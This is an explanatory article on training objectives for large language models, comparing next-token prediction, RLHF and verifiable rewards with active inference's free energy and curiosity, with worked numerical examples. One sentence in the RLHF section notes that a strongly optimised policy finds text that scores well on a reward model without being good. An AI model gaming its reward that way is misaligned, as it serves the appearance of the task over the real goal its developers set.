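# Active inference and curiosity as primary training objectives for large AI models

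## How large models are trained now, and what a new primary objective would replace

Some researchers draw training objectives for AI models from two bodies of theory, active inference and intrinsic motivation. A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Active inference began in neuroscience and holds that perception, learning and action all minimise one quantity, free energy. Intrinsic motivation covers rewards that a system computes from its own states or predictions, such as rewards for novelty or for becoming more certain.

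Developers of large models today first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in trillions of tokens of text. They then train the same network by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a person or an automatic process scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Active inference and curiosity are usually not the main objective in either stage.

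### Next-token prediction

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

and lower is better. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a likelihood to maximise.

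Suppose a text begins "The kettle is" and continues "on the stove".

| Next token | Probability from the model | Loss, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| on | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| stove | 0.125 | 2.079 |

The average loss is 1.386. Its exponential, the perplexity, is 4, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If training raises the probability of "stove" from 0.125 to 0.25, the average loss falls to 1.155. The loss depends only on the text, not on whether the kettle really was on the stove.

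The lowest average loss a model can reach is the entropy of its source, which is the average of −ln p over the source's outcomes, using their true probabilities. For a fair coin, it is 0.693. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the extra average loss from using probabilities q when outcomes follow p, and it is zero only when the two match. If a model gives a fair coin a 0.9 chance of heads, its average loss is 1.204, which is the coin's entropy of 0.693 plus a KL divergence of 0.511. That sum is the cross-entropy, which next-token training minimises. Training can shrink the divergence but not the entropy of the text, so the model does best in expectation by giving the text's true probabilities. This makes the loss a proper scoring rule, which matters for calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives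 answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a current training recipe in unusual detail. The team's largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. The team first trained it to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage used most of the compute. The team then trained it with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of AI agents at work.

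Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model given a quiz question may respond with another quiz question. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. This stage uses new data, but the loss is still next-token prediction.

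### Rewards from people and from checkers

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the actions are tokens, some of which may form commands to a search engine or a computer. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a task.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took its standard form in OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) treats as the canonical recipe. After supervised fine-tuning, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. If A scores two points higher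 than B, that chance is about 88%. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy under strong optimisation tends to find text that scores well without being good. The common safeguard is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

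Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref. For a given question, the policy that maximizes J is π*(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. J(π) equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence cannot be negative, so J is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The optimal policy gives the right answer with probability 0.40 at β = 1 and above 0.999 at β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, which is one way earlier training limits later training.

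Training with verifiable rewards needs no reward model when a program can compare an answer with a known solution, run a test suite or check a proof. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a full description of a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts, or rollouts, at one task. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantage. If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same, so the group provides no training signal.

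The standard GRPO formula includes the KL penalty, but the K2 Team left it out. They trained separate experts for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged the experts' weights into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes training similar specialists and then training a single model to match them. Some rewards in such recipes are not strictly verifiable. For K2-Horizon's knowledge-work expert, another language model checked the finished files against a list of criteria and gave a graded score.

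The share of training compute spent on this later stage varies by developer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports figures for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the shared base of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 1.12 million GPU-hours, while the preference tuning and reinforcement learning specific to its reasoning variant took about 97,000. At the largest companies, the later stage now appears to use more compute than pretraining. Lambert relays an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%.

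However, compute is a poor measure of how much a model learns. Morrison and colleagues found that 87% of the energy in the reasoning variant's own post-training was used to generate rollouts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, each rollout provides a single bit of feedback.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining can still add a great deal to a model's capability. Pretraining loss measures how well the raw model compresses text and does not depend on this later training, as Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

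Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly concentrates probability on answers it already favoured. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chess, where every move could be checked. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning, and rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had given almost none, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The K2 Team saw a similar mixture in their knowledge-work expert. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, mostly through concentration, but the share of tasks that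 none of 32 attempts solved also fell, from 9.3% to 1.9%.

### Why some researchers want another objective

The most practical complaint is the amount of human work. In a discussion that Zhang Yaqi reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远* (2026), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman says that post-training teams are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. Automatic checkers reduce the labelling, but people still have to build the tasks. Xu Chao's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis puts the major laboratories' data budgets for 2026 above $10 billion, and that single high-quality software-engineering tasks sell for more than $10,000.

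Human choices also shape rewards that look mechanical. On questions with known answers, K2-Horizon's instruction-following expert received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining to answer. The developers thus chose the threshold of one in four, above which guessing has a higher expected reward than declining.

Checking gets harder as models improve. Long reasoning takes a lot of work to read, and Yang and colleagues point out that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors near or beyond the limits of expert knowledge. Rewards based on a model's own certainty, or on agreement among its answers, avoid that work, but Yang and colleagues warn that they are more exposed to miscalibration and shared errors because less independent evidence supports them.

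Another complaint is that training on text gives a model no practice in acting, because a corpus records what other people did and what happened next, and nothing the model outputs in training changes the following line. This matters if the aim is a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) makes this point and adds the worry that good human text will run out within a decade. Wen considers a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton that agents should learn from their own experience, but objects that it moves the bottleneck from collecting data to designing rewards. He proposes replacing external rewards with a drive to minimise free energy.

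Parts of this case are already dated. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens behind K2-Horizon are synthetic, so a shortage of human text need not stop pretraining, although the models that generate such text learned from human writing. K2-Horizon's search expert also practised on the live web, which is not static text. The complaint about reward design has held up better. But the agent that Wen describes still needs preferences, such as not spilling corrosive chemicals, and these must be supplied too. The human work shrinks only if preferences turn out to be easier to supply than rewards.

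### Three jobs for an objective, and a test

A new objective could replace the pretraining loss, supply the reward in later training while leaving the pretraining loss unchanged, or only determine which texts, tasks or environments the model learns from.

The choice of training data can matter more than the loss or the reward, though it is easy to overlook because it changes neither. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps a standard training procedure and attributes essentially all its gains to better synthetic data and environments. For K2-Horizon's reasoning expert, the team ran the starting model eight times on each task, discarded the tasks it solved seven or eight times, and selected the 7,500 hardest of the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) collects many such methods, including some that select examples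 by the model's own uncertainty. A curiosity signal can likewise select the data while the model is still trained with next-token prediction or a verifiable reward.

A primary objective supplies most of the learning signal in a training stage. A bonus added to another objective does not qualify. For example, K2-Horizon's recipe gave the search and knowledge-work experts a small extra reward for keeping their output varied, with a weight of 0.0005, but the task score supplied most of the reward. A new primary objective also has to keep improving performance as compute grows. To replace all of current training, it has to work without a model that another objective trained first.

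Next-token prediction meets all three conditions. It starts from random parameters, and four K2-Horizon models whose sizes span nearly a tenfold range followed almost the same loss curve once the team normalised for scale. Verifiable rewards meet the first condition within their own training stage. Their results have mostly improved with more compute, but not always. In the chess experiments, single-attempt success kept rising with more reinforcement learning, and the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning in the 20-million-parameter model grew from 5% to 32% as the compute budget increased. But K2-Horizon's search expert stopped improving after 20 training steps.

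Verifiable rewards do not meet the last condition when training language models. A randomly initialised network almost never produces a correct answer, so in nearly every group of rollouts, every rollout scores zero. Shen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on language models therefore always starts from a pretrained one. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from self-play alone, without pretraining on human games, but a board game has a small set of legal moves and always ends with a result. Wen's proposal does not address this problem, because it uses a language model as the agent's world model and so keeps next-token pretraining.

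## Variational free energy and its relation to next-token prediction

Variational free energy, the quantity that Wen wants agents to minimise, measures how poorly a set of beliefs accounts for an observation. According to *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026), an active inference agent can lower it by changing its beliefs, by changing the parameters of its model of the world, or by acting so that it observes something else. A model in pretraining cannot act to change the text it observes, so only the changes to beliefs and parameters can be compared with next-token prediction.

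### An upper bound on surprise

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. It assigns a joint probability p(o, s) to each pair of an observation o and a hidden cause s. The surprise of an observation, measured in nats, is −ln p(o), the same formula as the loss on a single token.

Surprise is often impossible to compute, because p(o) is the sum of p(o, s) over every possible cause, and combinations of causes multiply quickly. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, describe the standard way around this. The agent holds a belief q(s), which can be any probability distribution over the causes, and computes

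F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

where E_q means the average over causes, weighted by q. This needs only the agent's own belief and its own model.

The joint probability p(o, s) equals p(s | o) × p(o). Substituting that into the formula gives

F = −ln p(o) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o))

Here p(s | o) is the posterior, the correct belief about the cause given the observation. F is therefore never below the surprise, and equals it only when the belief matches the posterior.

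The joint probability also equals p(o | s) × p(s), which gives

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the KL term, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior p(s) that the agent held before the observation. Accuracy is the other term, which measures how well the belief predicts the observation.

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3, and grass is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it did not. Someone sees wet grass. The joint probability of wet grass and rain is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and that of wet grass and no rain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total probability of wet grass is therefore 0.41, so the surprise is −ln 0.41 = 0.892 nats and the posterior probability of rain is 0.27/0.41 = 0.659. If the observer instead assigns rain a probability of 0.5, the variational free energy F is ln 0.5 − ½(ln 0.27 + ln 0.14)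 = 0.945 nats.

| Belief in rain | Complexity | Minus accuracy | F | Gap above surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the prior) | 0 | 1.158 | 1.158 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.857 | 0.945 | 0.053 |
| 0.659 (the posterior) | 0.273 | 0.619 | 0.892 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.204 | 0.105 | 1.309 | 0.418 |

Keeping the prior belief adds no complexity but predicts the wet grass badly. Certainty about rain predicts the wet grass best, but it has the highest free energy in the table because it moves further from the prior than one observation justifies.

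No belief can bring F below 0.892. The agent can lower F further only by changing its model or what it observes. If it learned that rain falls half the time, its surprise at wet grass would drop to 0.598. If it kept the original model but observed dry grass, its surprise would be 0.528.

### From statistics to a theory of the brain

The mathematics of variational free energy is older than its use in active inference. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) connects it to the Helmholtz machine, an early neural network that learned a generative model, and to expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between inferring hidden variables and refitting the model. Variational free energy is named for its resemblance to free energy in physics, but it is a measure of information.

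Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the free energy principle first as a theory of how the cortex responds to stimuli, and later as a theory of the whole brain. He argued that an animal has to stay within a narrow range of states to survive, as a fish has to stay in water, so it must keep its average surprise low over its life. The animal cannot compute its surprise, but it can minimise variational free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise.

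The 2009 paper by Friston and colleagues bears most directly on training objectives because it proposes to do without rewards. The researchers tested this on the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must first back away from a hill to gain enough speed to climb it. They specified a distribution of desired states instead of a reward, and the agent acted to make its expectations come true. But, as with Wen's agent, people still had to supply the preferences.

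The principle remains contentious. In the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), Maxwell Ramstead, who has written with Friston, reports that some adherents rank it with Darwin's theory of evolution, while detractors see an overhyped body of work that explains data after the fact. Ramstead himself thinks that in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype". The algebra above holds for any generative model, whether or not the principle succeeds as a theory of brains or living things.

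### Next-token loss is already a free energy

An autoregressive model, such as a next-token predictor, assigns a probability directly to the whole text and has no s in its generative model. There is nothing to hold a belief about, the gap to the posterior disappears, and F is simply −ln p(o). For a text of T tokens,

F = −ln p(x₁, …, x_T) = −Σ ln p(xₜ | all earlier tokens) = T × L

where L is the average next-token loss. In the earlier example, the free energy of "on the stove" is 4.16 nats, three times the average loss of 1.386. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) gives the general version for a robot, in which free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of the next observation given past observations and actions. Without actions and hidden variables, that is next-token prediction.

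A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, computes billions of internal values, but the text fully determines them, so they are not hidden variables in the relevant sense. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) reinterprets the ordinary transformer but does not propose a new way to train it. It treats attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, as a belief about which earlier position matters. The resulting bound is tight only if those weights match the true posterior.

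The penalised reward used in reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same form. Dividing J by −β gives

−J/β = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − average of r/β

This is complexity minus accuracy, with the reference model as the prior and r/β in place of ln p(o | s). The optimal policy π* is the corresponding posterior. Developers who keep the penalty therefore already minimise a free energy in this stage too.

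### Hidden causes that the model never names

Text has hidden causes, such as the writer's opinion or the topic, whether or not the model has variables for them. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) illustrates this with a hidden coin flip Z. Every symbol in a sequence copies Z, except for random errors. Suppose the error rate is 10% and the first three symbols are all 1.

| Symbol | Probability of 1 if Z = 1 is known | Probability from an ideal autoregressive model | Loss of the autoregressive model |
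|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.198 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.890 | 0.116 |

The autoregressive model has to infer the probability that Z is 1 from the symbols so far. Its total loss is 1.008 nats, which equals the free energy of a model with an explicit Z and the correct posterior. Adding the hidden variable does not lower the best possible loss, because an autoregressive model can represent any distribution over sequences. But it can change how hard the distribution is to learn. Fleuret argues that inferring hidden quantities from tokens already generated takes extra capacity, and that a few wrong tokens can cause further errors.

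The example also shows where complexity enters next-token training. If the model had known Z from the start, its total loss would have been 0.316. The actual loss is 0.692 higher, which is almost exactly ln 2, or one bit, the information in a coin flip. This excess comes from higher losses on the early symbols, while the model is still learning the hidden cause.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) proves a general form of this for sequences in which a model must infer a rule from examples in its context, such as a regression line or the secret code in the game Mastermind. The summed next-token loss equals the length of a prequential code, a compression scheme that encodes each item using a model fitted to the items before it. A simple rule takes few examples to learn, so it gives a short code. Minimising next-token loss therefore favours networks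 that infer simple rules with low error. However, the researchers found that current methods can underfit and can fail on new kinds of task.

The result covers the rule that a network infers from its context, not the network's weights. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) gives a similar account of the weights, treating the excess loss that accumulates before training converges as the number of bits needed to describe the final model. But each training step lowers the loss on the current batch and does not directly minimise this accumulated excess.

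### Adding hidden variables

In the rain example, anyone can compute the posterior by hand. When a neural network links causes to observations, the sum over causes is usually out of reach. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder to train such models on large datasets. One network, the encoder, takes an observation and outputs a belief about the hidden variables, typically a mean and a standard deviation for each. Another network, the decoder, takes a sample from that belief and predicts the observation. Training adjusts both to raise the evidence lower bound,

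ELBO = E_q[ln p(o | s)] − KL(q(s) ‖ p(s))

The evidence lower bound equals −F, where F is the variational free energy, so raising the bound lowers free energy. The obvious estimate of the gradient through a random sample is too noisy to use. Kingma and Welling instead wrote each sample as the mean plus the standard deviation times random noise, so that training can adjust the mean and standard deviation directly.

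Language poses a particular difficulty for these models because a strong decoder can predict text well from earlier tokens and may learn to ignore the hidden variables. The encoder then does best by always outputting the prior, the complexity falls to zero, and the result is an ordinary language model. *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure, known as posterior collapse, in the variational autoencoder used for comparison. The paper's own models, trained from scratch on the evidence lower bound, have no encoder. For each text, training fits a set of hidden vectors with 16 to 64 steps of gradient descent, then updates the decoder. This adds substantial computation, and the models had only 38 to 76 million parameters.

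Fleuret tested a less compute-intensive design at a larger scale. The Free Transformer is a standard language model that receives 16 random bits per token at its middle layer. During training, an encoder produces those bits from the whole text, but during generation the model draws them at random. The encoder shares the first half of the language model's layers, so it adds only about 3% to the compute of the 8-billion-parameter version.

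The encoder could cheat by using the bits to pass the answer to the decoder. The complexity term discourages this, but too strong a penalty causes posterior collapse. Fleuret's compromise was to charge only for information above a threshold κ:

loss = next-token loss + average over tokens of max(0, KL − κ)

The objective does not penalize the first κ nats per token, so it can fall below the true surprise and is not strictly a free energy. With κ at four bits per token, the encoder passed the tokens straight through, and downstream performance collapsed. The ordinary model's loss was about 2.6 bits per token, so four bits were more than enough to specify the tokens.

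Fleuret trained the 8-billion-parameter Free Transformer on 1 trillion tokens with κ at half a bit and compared it with a standard transformer. It scored higher than the standard model on the coding test HumanEval+ (29.9% against 26.8%), the arithmetic test GSM8K (33.1% against 32.1%) and the broad knowledge test MMLU (62.3% against 59.2%). Both models scored 79.9% on the common-sense test HellaSwag, and the Free Transformer scored lower on the harder science questions of ARC (53.5% against 54.2%). Fleuret tuned the training settings for the standard model and reused them for the Free Transformer, which may understate the benefit. But some of the differences look like noise. In shorter runs on 200 billion tokens, the standard model scored 35.6% on CommonsenseQA, while the Free Transformer scored 29.2% with a quarter of a bit and 45.0% with half a bit.

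*Flexible Language Modeling in Continuous Space with Transformer-based Autoregressive Flows* (2025) turns tokens into continuous vectors, which serve as the hidden variables, and models their sequence by maximising the evidence lower bound. Ruan and Band (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, instead treat the unwritten reasoning behind a text as the hidden variable. In a form of expectation-maximization, a language model repeatedly proposes thoughts that could have led to the text, then trains on the text and thoughts together. A 1-billion-parameter model improved over at least three rounds and clearly outperformed models trained on the raw text. This was continued pretraining on limited mathematical data, so the model built on earlier next-token training.

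These models gain an explicit variable that can set a property of a whole passage, such as whether a review is positive, but they lose an exact measure of how well they predict. An autoregressive model's loss is its surprise, whereas a high free energy may come from either a poor generative model or a poor belief, and the value alone does not distinguish the two. Kong and colleagues, for example, can report only upper bounds on perplexity.

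### The dispute over what is missing

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models already fit the active inference framework, except that they mostly do not perceive the results of their actions. Like active inference agents, they have a generative model and update it to reduce prediction error, and they can act because their words affect readers and software. On this view, a proposal to pretrain by minimising free energy adds nothing to the loss. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) observes that AI researchers independently arrived at the objective that theories of predictive coding attribute to the brain, but argues that foundation models still lack actions, compositional structure and episodic memory.

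Others put more weight on uncertainty. Raffa and Acciai, in *Free Energy Principle and Active Inference in Neural Language Models*, accept the common goal of reducing prediction error but point out that language models learn statistically, without explicit Bayesian inference, and were not designed to model uncertainty as biological systems do. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes agents that do use explicit Bayesian inference. They have tables of probabilities that link hidden states to observations, and they infer both the current state and how states change. Leventov and plex's Alignment Forum overview, *Free Energy Principle*, relays the argument that such designs favour beliefs that people can interpret. Leventov also co-wrote *Predictive Minds*, so the two positions are compatible to a degree.

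For pretraining on fixed text, the first camp is right about the loss. The coin example also weakens the complaint about hidden causes, because a model with the lowest possible loss must predict as if it held the correct posterior. But a real model may not reach that loss, and an implicit posterior is difficult to inspect or use. To choose the observation that would tell it most about Z, an agent needs its current belief about Z in a usable form. Adding hidden variables does not guarantee that form. The Free Transformer's bits, for example, have no assigned meaning, unlike "rain" in a hand-built model.

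The case is stronger for uncertainty about parameters. The equation F = T × L holds only if the parameters do not count as hidden causes. If they do, a full treatment needs a belief q(θ) over the parameters θ, and

F = KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) − E_q[ln p(text | θ)]

Ordinary pretraining finds one good value of θ and leaves out the KL term, so it does not record how firmly the data support that value. An estimate of 0.9 for wet grass after rain looks the same whether it comes from ten rainy days or ten thousand, though new evidence should move the estimate based on ten days much more. Kingma and Welling also used single values for the parameters in their experiments and put the version that learns a distribution over them in an appendix. Storing even a separate mean and standard deviation for each parameter would double the 375 billion numbers in the largest K2-Horizon model. A more basic obstacle,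 according to Raffa and Acciai, is that the computation needed for Bayesian inference can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

The gap in action has narrowed since 2023. Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to close as models' outputs entered later training data, as developers trained on conversations with users, and perhaps through continuous learning. K2-Horizon's synthetic text and live web practice close part of that loop, but its search expert learned to act from a task reward, not from prediction error. Variational free energy alone could not have replaced that reward, because it scores beliefs about an observation that has already arrived. Active inference uses a different quantity, expected free energy, to compare actions before their results are known.

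## Expected free energy as a rule for choosing actions

An agent choosing an action has no observation to score yet, so it has to average over the observations that each action might produce. Active inference does this with expected free energy, written G. The agent computes G for each plan, a fixed sequence of future actions, and favours plans with low G. Active inference papers usually call these plans policies, but in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that can react to new observations.

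Besides a generative model, the calculation needs a preference distribution p̃(o), which gives high probability to the observations that the agent should seek. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write G for one time step of a plan u as

G(u) = E_q(o,s|u)[ln q(s | u) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Here q(s | u) is the agent's prediction of the hidden state under the plan. The biased model p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) × q(s | o, u) combines the agent's preferences about observations with its ordinary beliefs about what causes them. For a longer plan, the agent adds up G over the time steps.

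### Information, preferences, risk and ambiguity

Substituting the biased model into the definition gives

G(u) = −E_q(o|u)[KL(q(s | o, u) ‖ q(s | u))] − E_q(o|u)[ln p̃(o)]

The average KL divergence is the information gain, which measures how far the agent expects the observation to move its belief about the hidden state. The average of ln p̃(o) is the preference fit. Both terms have a minus sign in G, so a plan with a low G is informative, leads to preferred observations, or both.

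The same quantity also splits another way:

G(u) = KL(q(o | u) ‖ p̃(o)) + E_q(s|u)[H(o | s, u)]

The KL divergence is the risk, the mismatch between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. The other term is the ambiguity, the average entropy of the observation when the hidden state is known. The two splits give the same total because information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Champion, Bowman and colleagues prove this in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* for models in which actions affect observations only by changing the state.

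Suppose two hidden states are equally likely. The action "inspect" produces observation a in one state and b in the other, so it reveals the state. The action "stay" always produces observation c and reveals nothing. (The state can include whether the agent has inspected, which satisfies the condition in the proof.) Inspecting gains ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information, whatever the agent's preferences are.

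| Preferences for a, b, c | Action | Information gain | Minus preference fit | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | inspect | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | stay | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | inspect | 0.693 | 2.303 | 1.609 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | stay | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The agent inspects under the milder preferences and stays under the stronger ones. An agent that considered only preference fit would stay in both cases, because c is always its favourite observation. If a and b remain equally preferred, the agent switches from inspecting to staying when the preference for c reaches 0.5.

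Throughout the table, the state and action together determine the observation, so ambiguity is zero and G equals the risk. Suppose instead that inspection gives the right answer only 80% of the time. Under the milder preferences, the risk of inspecting is still 0.511, but the ambiguity rises to 0.500 and G to 1.011, so the agent stays. Inspection has to be about 86% accurate before the agent chooses it.

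In the derivation that Millidge and colleagues describe, the agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^(−G), so it does not always take the plan with the lowest score. It would inspect 60% of the time under the milder preferences and 20% under the stronger ones. These figures match the total preference for a and b in each case.

Expected free energy G has another term when the agent is unsure about the parameters θ of its own model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) defines G as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty, where novelty is the expected information gain about θ. To calculate novelty, an agent needs a belief about its parameters, which ordinary pretraining does not provide.

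Scoring every plan quickly becomes impractical. Two possible actions over 20 steps give more than a million plans, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^15 plans of just three tokens. Champion and colleagues point to tree search as one way to avoid enumerating them all. Fixed plans also miss much of the reason for gathering information, which is to choose later actions based on what is observed. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains that G(u) does not represent this dependence, so it leaves out conditional plans such as "inspect, then go left after a and right after b."

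### The dark room

If the agent in the example minimised expected surprise and had no preferences, it would stay forever. Staying has an expected surprise of zero, while inspecting has an expected surprise of 0.693 because its observation is as unpredictable as a coin flip. This is an example of the dark-room objection: if animals minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, silent room and remain there? Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discussed the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

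A theory based on prediction error has to explain why hunger would make the occupant leave a dark room, since the occupant can easily predict getting hungry there. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) makes this point and quotes the philosopher Colin Klein's forecast: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, argue that animals have prior beliefs, some of them innate, that make hunger and dehydration surprising. By that standard, staying in a dark room is very surprising for a human. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat, by contrast, might expect to spend long periods in one. In the example, an agent with preferences of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 gives staying a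 score of 2.303 and inspecting 0.105, so it leaves.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on information gain instead. An agent that minimises error over a long period should accept some surprise now to learn how to avoid more later. With equal preferences for all three observations, G ranks actions by information gain alone, and its value is 0.405 for inspecting and 1.099 for staying. If the hidden state does not change, this reason to leave disappears once the agent knows that state, and the two actions then score the same. Strong preferences for c also outweigh the information gain, even before the agent has learned the state.

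The choice of action therefore depends mostly on preferences, which worries Sun and Firestone. They compare the reply to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation could fit any behaviour. Similarly, if people leave dark rooms because they predict they will leave, one could also say that they donate to charity because they predict they will donate.

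This is a serious objection to a theory that is supposed to explain all behaviour. It matters less for engineering, where a flexible objective can be useful even if it explains nothing about animals. But choosing to minimise G leaves the agent's behaviour largely undetermined until someone specifies its preferences.

### Where preferences come from, and whether they are rewards

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer Sun and Firestone with an account of how animals acquire preferences. Some are innate predictions about the body, such as an expectation of adequate blood glucose that persists even during a famine. Others come from habits and social learning. Whether a prediction acts as a goal or a belief depends on its precision, the confidence the brain assigns to it. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics may work to make that true, or may revise the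 expectation after poor results.

This flexibility is a problem in an artificial agent, because an agent that can revise its preferences along with its beliefs can lower G by coming to prefer whatever already happens. For example, an agent that had always stayed, and learned its preferences from what it saw, would end up preferring c. Champion and colleagues put the agent's predictions in a forecast distribution and its preferences in a separate target distribution. The designer then has to supply the target distribution or a process for learning it.

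When expected free energy (G) is used to choose actions, the log of the preference distribution acts as a reward function. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses G to choose experiments on human participants, treats the preference term as expected utility with reward ln p̃(o). *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, turning a reward R into preferences proportional to e^R. Rewards of 0, 0 and 0.288 for a, b and c give preferences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, while rewards of 0, 0 and 2.079 give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Dividing by the sum to get probabilities shifts every log preference by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice of action.

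The designer of an active inference agent still has to choose how to weigh reward against information, which limits a common claim for the method. Millidge and colleagues report that its supporters see an advantage over methods that add an exploration bonus ad hoc, because G already contains information gain. One nat of information offsets one nat of log preference, but the designer decides how many nats a reward is worth. Multiplying the reward for c by about seven makes the agent stay instead of inspecting. Some formulations make this choice explicit by setting preferences proportional to e^(R/λ), where λ works like the weight β in the penalised reward for language models.

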